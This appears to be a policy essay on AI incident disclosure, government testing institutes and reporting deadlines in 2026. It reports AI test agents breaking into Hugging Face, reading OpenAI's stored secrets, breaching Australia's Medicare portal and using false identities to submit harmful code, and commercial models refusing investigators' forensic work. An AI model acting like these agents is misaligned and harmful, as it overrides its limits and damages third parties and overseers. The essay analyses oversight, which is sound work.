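Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency preparedness exercises, about three-quarters of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants generally knew more about emergency procedures, felt more competent and confident, and better understood their own roles and those of their partners. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans. The reviewers couldn't tell whether these gains lasted or improved the response to a real emergency, because few studies had measured either.

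Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched for studies that could help public health agencies run better exercises and found 15. Most relied on surveys of participants or the organisers' own reflections to judge how the exercises went. Only six gave enough information to pass more than half of the reviewers' quality checks. Research on how exercises affect real emergencies was still underdeveloped eight years after the earlier review.

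The one unusually good case is the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. That March, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise in which 108 people, mainly commanders, talked through the response to about 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents. In Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time on 187 casualties from a simulated attack at Manchester airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

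Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to that year's attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa (38%) said the same of that exercise, and three of those five had also attended Socrates. The samples are very small, but they give no sign that the tabletop exercise helped more.

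The researchers also compared the 36 people who had been to an exercise with the 50 who hadn't, on 18 measures. The two groups differed clearly on only one, how well they felt their own training had prepared them. They rated their personal performance about the same. Communication with other organisations was the survey's closest measure of a channel, and people who had been to an exercise rated it slightly lower than those who hadn't (3.42 against 3.64), though a gap that small could easily be chance.

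Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Nobody compared what happened to patients, and the respondents were volunteers describing their own work. The interviews are more persuasive than the survey because people named particular decisions. One responder said, "I behaved differently that night", having learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries.

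Contacts helped too. Several people recognised colleagues from Socrates and got straight to work. But much of the benefit came from written plans and action cards that people had practised using. Each hospital already knew how many casualties to expect under a new plan that the exercises had tested, so ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round asking who could take ten patients. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes until they found their action card, and then worked "like clockwork". They weren't sure this would have happened if the exercise had been six months earlier.

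If a few months are enough to raise that doubt among hospital staff, there is little reason to expect that a four-hour meeting in June 2024 improved anyone's reactions in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts, so readers can trace fairly closely who knew what and when.

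| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an OpenAI test first write to a Hugging Face account without permission |
| 5 July | After an internal server fails, OpenAI's staff notice odd activity on it and open a security incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having told law enforcement, and doesn't know who was behind it |
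| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face again |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face for weaknesses in May, nearly two months before the main attack.

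Press coverage focused on how long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face about the break-in. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, put the delay at ten days, though by OpenAI's own chronology it was nine. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know about the break-in, which began early on 11 July and triggered an alert only around midday on the 19th. OpenAI then took at most a day and a half to reach Hugging Face with evidence. A perfect channel between the two companies could have saved some of that day and a half, but better monitoring could have saved the other eight days. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

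On 17 July, however, the two companies were already in touch. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server at some point, and OpenAI had had an unexplained security incident less than two weeks before. If the investigators had found the name by the 17th, and had been talking to OpenAI's security engineers instead of answering a customer's question, they might have made the connection that day. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack. But on 19 July agents also broke out into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and two days' warning might have prevented that.

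The match on 20 July depended on specific evidence. OpenAI named the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face then reported the server's name and an outside storage account that both companies had found. People who had never met could have done this, as long as each knew whom to send the list to.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains a better argument for standing contacts. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. A known person at one of the providers might have lifted the block within an hour. (Hugging Face saw a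 further advantage in GLM-5.2, which was that no stolen passwords had to leave its systems, so it might have turned the offer down.)

Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI realised it was involved, according to a Reuters report summarised by Paganini (2026). By 23 July the White House was monitoring the matter, though Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, doesn't mention who told the White House. In September members of a Senate subcommittee were still writing to OpenAI for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

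OpenAI has a long-standing testing relationship with both CAISI and UK AISI, but it mentions neither in its account of the first response. It names its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face, and the developer of the server software. OpenAI may have called CAISI on 20 July and left this out, so the account doesn't show whether the relationship helped.

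Government testing before release probably couldn't have prevented the incident. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. CAISI's announced agreements cover testing before and after release, and a company has no obvious reason to send a government tester a model it doesn't plan to release. The agreements may have private terms on internal models, but nobody has said so.

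### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

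At least two months, and perhaps three, passed between the breach and the notice. How much the channel is to blame depends on when OpenAI found out. If it discovered the breach in September while reviewing old records, it may have told Canberra within days. If it knew in June, somebody decided to wait. The dates of the breach and the notice don't show which happened.

Australia had a possible contact with OpenAI through its Cyber Security Centre, which had watched the 2024 exercise in Reston that OpenAI took part in. No public account suggests that anyone used this connection or identifies the official OpenAI eventually told. There is also no sign that a testing relationship with Britain or the United States got the news to Australia sooner.

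### When the testers had the accident

UK AISI had its own incident in July, when agents in its cyber tests took the 19 unauthorised actions that it later disclosed. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that these happened in 10 of the 122 runs and that 17 of them involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most striking case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, but a person there rejected it.

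UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. Testers have good reason to want such access, but it makes a mistake in the test much more dangerous. A company that gives an institute this kind of access is also trusting it to keep the model contained.

Anthropic acknowledged the episode in August and said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In September a review of the institute's transcripts was still under way. The working relationship seems to have been useful here, since a company can learn from transcripts of its model misbehaving. The evidence would be stronger if either side had said when UK AISI first told Anthropic, and whether it phoned an engineer or sent a formal notice. It would also help to know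 when and how the people whose project the agent approached were told.

A few weeks later, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. The US government was also involved, so this was not simply a punishment for the July tests.

Axios reported in August that, since the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Either the companies had known and kept quiet, or they looked carefully only after OpenAI had been embarrassed. Informal contact with governments doesn't seem to have made these cases public any sooner.

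### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Some governments now require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The White House's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The article doesn't specify a deadline, a penalty or the office that should receive the reports.

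These deadlines can be tested against the Hugging Face case, but the result depends almost entirely on when the clock starts.

| If the clock had started when… | 72 hours would end on | 15 days would end on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opened its internal security incident (5 July) | 8 July, before the break-in | 20 July |
| OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | 23 July | 4 August |

In the second row, the law adds nothing, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In the first row, officials would have had a report under New York's deadline more than two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But on 5 July OpenAI's staff thought they had a malfunctioning server, so they rebuilt it and went on. As enacted, SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so even the break-in might not have qualified, let alone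 a server failure.

A reporting duty that begins when the company learns of an incident also does nothing to speed up discovery. It may even slightly discourage it, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring monitoring or the reporting of near misses. A near-miss rule would be more likely to catch an event like the one on 5 July, but it would also produce many reports about servers.

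A duty to report clearly helps when a company knows about an incident and would prefer not to disclose it. It could have mattered in the Medicare case, if OpenAI knew in June. Even then, a report to California or New York wouldn't have reached the Australian government unless a state official passed it on, and that official would have needed to know whom to tell.

A duty to report incidents can replace the goodwill that gets a company to make the first report, but someone still has to be there to read the report, even on a Sunday, understand it, and ring back to ask which of the agents' passwords still work. The FAA's disclosure programme for airlines has both a 24-hour deadline and an inspector who usually knows the airline.

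Mandatory reporting and informal contact can also interfere with each other. If CAISI received the mandatory reports, an engineer who mentioned an odd result to a CAISI tester on the phone would have to wonder whether she had triggered a 72-hour reporting deadline, and her company's lawyers would probably tell her to stop mentioning such results. Sending the reports to a different office would protect those conversations, but the people who best understand the model might then hear about the incident late.

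Companies could warn one another directly instead, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter them, even where sharing incidents would be lawful. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, but few details of how it works are public. Felstead's preferred remedy is clearer legal protection for companies that cooperate on safety. This would help OpenAI warn Anthropic, but it wouldn't have helped much in July, because Hugging Face isn't on Felstead's list of the Forum's members. The victims of an escaped agent will also often be hospitals or government offices, which don't belong to such groups.

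An easier improvement would be to copy the NHS's six-monthly communications test. CAISI or UK AISI could ring each company's emergency number on a Sunday night, without warning, and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to shut down a running evaluation. The companies could test the institutes in the same way. Nobody would have to write a scenario, and after a few years there would be figures on whether the channels work.

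## What happened in 2026 when publication stopped and access was withdrawn

In 2026 the US government twice removed part of the testing arrangements, which gives some idea of how useful each part was. From June, CAISI kept testing American models but reportedly had orders not to publish reports on them. In September UK AISI lost early access to new models for about six weeks, although it still had its staff, methods and contacts at the companies.

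Researchers call events like these natural experiments, because they change something that nobody would have agreed to change for a study. The best ones change only one thing, but in these two cases other things were changing too. CAISI was losing directors while it lost permission to publish, and UK AISI had just had a serious accident with one of Anthropic's models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
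| April | CAISI's director, Collin Burns, loses the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| May | CAISI takes down documentation about its testing agreements with companies |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified assessments |
| June | The administration reportedly tells CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models |
| July | Fall leaves; CAISI and UK AISI publish a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
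| 3 August | The White House finalises a testing framework but doesn't release it |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without having given it to UK AISI |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House has asked companies to let American agencies test first |
| 11 October | News breaks that the White House has dropped the request |
| 8 November | Former officials say CAISI's staff now answer informally to the White House |
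| 1 December | UK AISI publishes results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Who was running CAISI

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about CAISI's troubles on 13 August. He said many people thought Burns had lost his job because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns used to work (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Fall left after three months. Khanna writes in one paragraph that Fall resigned and in another cites reports that the White House ousted him, so it isn't clear how willingly he left. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director while keeping his existing job. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News.

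The White House seems to have helped run CAISI since the spring. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre around April. Senator Budd's June letter in favour of publication went to the same two men, so he may have been writing to CAISI's managers without knowing it. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

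Some people think this could help CAISI by making it more prominent and perhaps better funded. They have a point about prominence. In September Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain, and Anthropic appears to have complied. An obscure part of the Commerce Department would have had more trouble getting a company to do that. CAISI had not received any extra money by November.

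Critics told ABC News they feared that the White House might politicise CAISI's decisions, or that CAISI's findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but a change would be hard to detect in an unpublished report.

### The security case for secrecy

Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities pass a secret threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government then asks participating companies for up to 30 days' access before they release the model even to trusted partners. There is no public definition of a covered model, so outsiders can't tell which models the government ought to be examining.

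The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a framework for this voluntary testing. Sherri Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

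Press reports also linked the halt in publication to national security. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A report that an unreleased American model can take over a corporate network would show a foreign intelligence service which company to steal from. A company that knew the exact threshold might also train its model to score just below it.

The second argument is a weak reason to hide the framework from the public. The leading AI companies have the most reason to game the threshold, and they presumably read the framework before agreeing to it in August.

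National security also doesn't easily explain everything that stopped. Khanna cited a report that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study these and publish as appropriate. Publishing how often a Chinese chatbot repeats the party line is unlikely to reveal American secrets. CAISI may have lacked the staff to do the work, or the administration may have lost interest in it.

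### What companies, Congress and allies lost

The companies that CAISI tests probably lost the least. A ban on publishing doesn't stop CAISI from sending OpenAI a private vulnerability report, and private reports led to most of the documented fixes. By August, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. That suggests OpenAI finds the testing useful, though it may just find CAISI comfortable to work with.

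Smaller developers and the businesses that buy AI systems lost more, because they had only ever seen what CAISI published.

Khanna's letter to Lutnick gives some idea of what Congress lost. Khanna could hardly check CAISI's test results when he had to ask whether the centre was still allowed to report them. He asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the removal of documents about the testing agreements, and the block on model assessments. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of powerful Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director, and gave Lutnick until 1 September to reply.

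Khanna could be much more specific about Kimi K3, because CAISI and UK AISI had published an assessment of it in July. He quoted their finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August the same model escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet, and Khanna could point to a warning that was only weeks old. He had nothing similar about an unreleased American model and didn't ask for it. His questions about models, like Budd's main examples, were about China.

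The joint assessment also shows that Britain's institute, America's closest testing partner, was still working with CAISI after the reported order. There is no public record of what the two institutes share privately, so it's hard to say what Britain lost. Countries without their own testing institute had depended more on what the Americans published.

UK AISI partly made up for the halt in American publication by continuing to publish results on American models. A security manager in Ohio could still read its findings on how well OpenAI's latest model attacks a network. This complicates the natural experiment, because the halt would have done more damage if Britain had stopped publishing too. It also means the White House's request in September threatened one of the American public's remaining sources of official test results.

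The US government presumably kept learning a good deal. American agencies had access under CAISI's agreements, and Executive Order 14409 gave them a further claim on the most dangerous models. But the most important result is missing, because nobody outside the government knows whether testers found more or fewer flaws after June, or whether companies fixed them faster. Congress could ask for quarterly figures without asking for the details of any flaw. If the figures held up, proponents of the written-findings view would have to concede that most of the benefit comes from private reports. If they fell, the cause might be the end of publication, the loss of two directors or both.

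### How Britain lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the model. Fable 5.1, for general use, had extra safeguards against helping with hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards, available only to vetted users. After the launch, UK AISI could presumably try only Fable 5.1, as an ordinary customer.

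METR, a private American evaluator, did have access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was assessing how far the model could speed up AI research, so its work could not replace UK AISI's cyber tests.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models before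 release, unless earlier US reviews had finished early enough for UK AISI to run its own tests before release.

The White House's request could exclude Britain from pre-release testing even without mentioning it, because UK AISI would have to wait until American agencies had finished with a model. If a company finishes a model 45 days before launch and American agencies keep it for 30, UK AISI still has 15 days, which is enough for its standard tests. If the company finishes the model only 30 days before launch, UK AISI gets no access until the public does.

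Anthropic's decision may also have been a response to UK AISI's cyber test that July, in which its Mythos 5 model had taken most of the unauthorised actions. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it a week later. A company could reasonably hesitate to send the same testers a stronger model. METR's access doesn't rule this out, because METR was not only American but was also doing less dangerous tests.

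Still, the White House's request is the better explanation. It also covered OpenAI. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners. The request was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because Anthropic knew what might happen if it refused. Earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and security leaders had objected that this put defenders at a disadvantage, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

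Anthropic may have withheld more than one model from UK AISI. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model to the institute. METR, meanwhile, had recorded its observations on an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, by 23 September, more than two weeks before the White House's reported change of mind.

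### Trust or diplomacy?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. The Straits Times wrote that American developers could now share models with UK AISI before release "without running afoul of" the administration. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that early access would continue.

The public explanation for the reversal is almost entirely diplomatic. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Ministers have an incentive to claim credit for good news, so this account may leave out other people's work. OpenAI and Anthropic may have argued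 for UK AISI in private, but neither was talking to the press.

Trust could have mattered in two ways. First, UK AISI's record of useful tests strengthened Narayan's case, and a minister might not have spent time on a weaker institute. Second, the reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. If they had used the White House's request as an excuse to drop a tester they disliked, they could have stayed away after 11 October.

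UK AISI still had some contact with Anthropic. Twelve days after the reported reversal, it published a study of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July, and Anthropic separately analysed the same conduct, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The work concerned an older model, so it did not require permission to share a new one.

I think diplomacy mostly explains why the hold ended, and trust partly explains whatever access followed. Narayan evidently didn't think either had solved the problem permanently. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

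### Testing since October

The best evidence that access returned is that UK AISI published test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December. It ran them on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that this network has no deliberately planted way in and has stronger defences than "The Last Ones", which Mythos Preview had completed in April. Both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

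GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably higher than 78%.

UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI presumably arranged that, since ordinary customers can't switch the safeguards off. The relationship was therefore giving UK AISI valuable access by the end of November, even if the tests came after release. The publication date doesn't show whether they did, and neither does the special access, which a company can also give to a model already on sale.

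It is less clear whether access to Anthropic's models had returned. The obvious test is the release announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, about four weeks after the reported reversal. METR had examined the model. In its December post, UK AISI named only OpenAI's models as having solved Zero Energy and said it expected to test other companies' models in future. UK AISI may have had Mythos 5.2 early for other purposes, but it had apparently not yet run its hardest cyber test on the model.

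METR's report on Mythos 5.2 also shows that when a private evaluator does the work, the developer may be able to edit what the public reads. METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was open about this and took no payment, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the final text. In Parliament on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

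Britain, by contrast, made considerable use of what its testers wrote. Constantin reported that after the Zero Energy results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The centre may well have known the result already, since it had advised UK AISI on its harder simulations, but publication mattered because the organisations it was warning had not known.

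UK AISI also wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI's abilities could exceed people's capacity to oversee and control it. The institute called this belief highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter at the hearing with Byrne and published it the same day. He called UK AISI a "global asset" and proposed that independent experts, perhaps working inside AI companies, should check whether developers were managing risks properly. The letter gave Parliament something to examine, but it wasn't the only reason Burnham changed his position. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he also credits conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and with other leaders.

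### How the three views did

As far as anyone can tell, the American halt hurt outsiders much more than insiders, as someone who thinks written findings matter most would have expected. Khanna was left asking for explanations, while American agencies gained a new route to the most capable models. Written methods also held up well against staff turnover, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in the same month that Fall left.

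The British episode fits this view less well. In September, UK AISI had all its test plans, software and old reports, but it couldn't use them to learn anything new about a model it didn't have. Its earlier written work may have indirectly influenced the risk assessment of Mythos 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cyber tests. UK AISI's incident report was probably one of these.

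During those six weeks, access didn't follow trust, contrary to what people who put the relationship first would have expected. Britain lost its turn to test after working with Anthropic for more than two years, while the Americans were given priority despite going through three heads of CAISI in about four months. Because this compares a company's own government with a foreign one, it shows that the company's government can override trust, not that trust is worthless. That political risk makes cooperation harder to sustain.

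UK AISI published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra and supply-chain attacks four days after the White House's request became public, even though it had a strong motive in late September to go easy on companies to keep its access. This is evidence against the view that closeness weakens testing, but it is only one finding, and the work must have started earlier.

This view's concern about dependence was justified, but perhaps directed at the wrong party. The pressure that most restricted testing and publication in 2026 came from the White House. UK AISI now needs Washington's goodwill as well as the companies', and might someday be tempted to soften a finding that would embarrass the American government. Keeping testers away from a company's engineers would not remove that temptation. Even a British law requiring companies to hand over their models might not help much, because an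 American company could receive conflicting orders from the two governments.

### The people who left

CAISI kept its access through changes of director, so the formal relationship can't have depended much on any one of them. Burns had no time to build contacts as director, and Fall had about three months. The people who run the tests probably had the know-how and the useful contacts. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but not who left or what they did, so it is hard to judge how much the centre lost.

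The planned move of three senior officials to the White House could either preserve or weaken working relationships with companies. The officials would keep their contacts, and engineers who used to call them might still do so. But testers who stay at CAISI would lose experienced colleagues, and companies might no longer be sure which office to call first.

Britain had much steadier leadership. On 23 September, while UK AISI was still shut out of Mythos 5.1, the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This continuity didn't protect the institute's access, but it may have helped the institute pick up the work quickly once access returned. Comparing when companies delivered each model with when UK AISI delivered each report would be a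 better way to find out.
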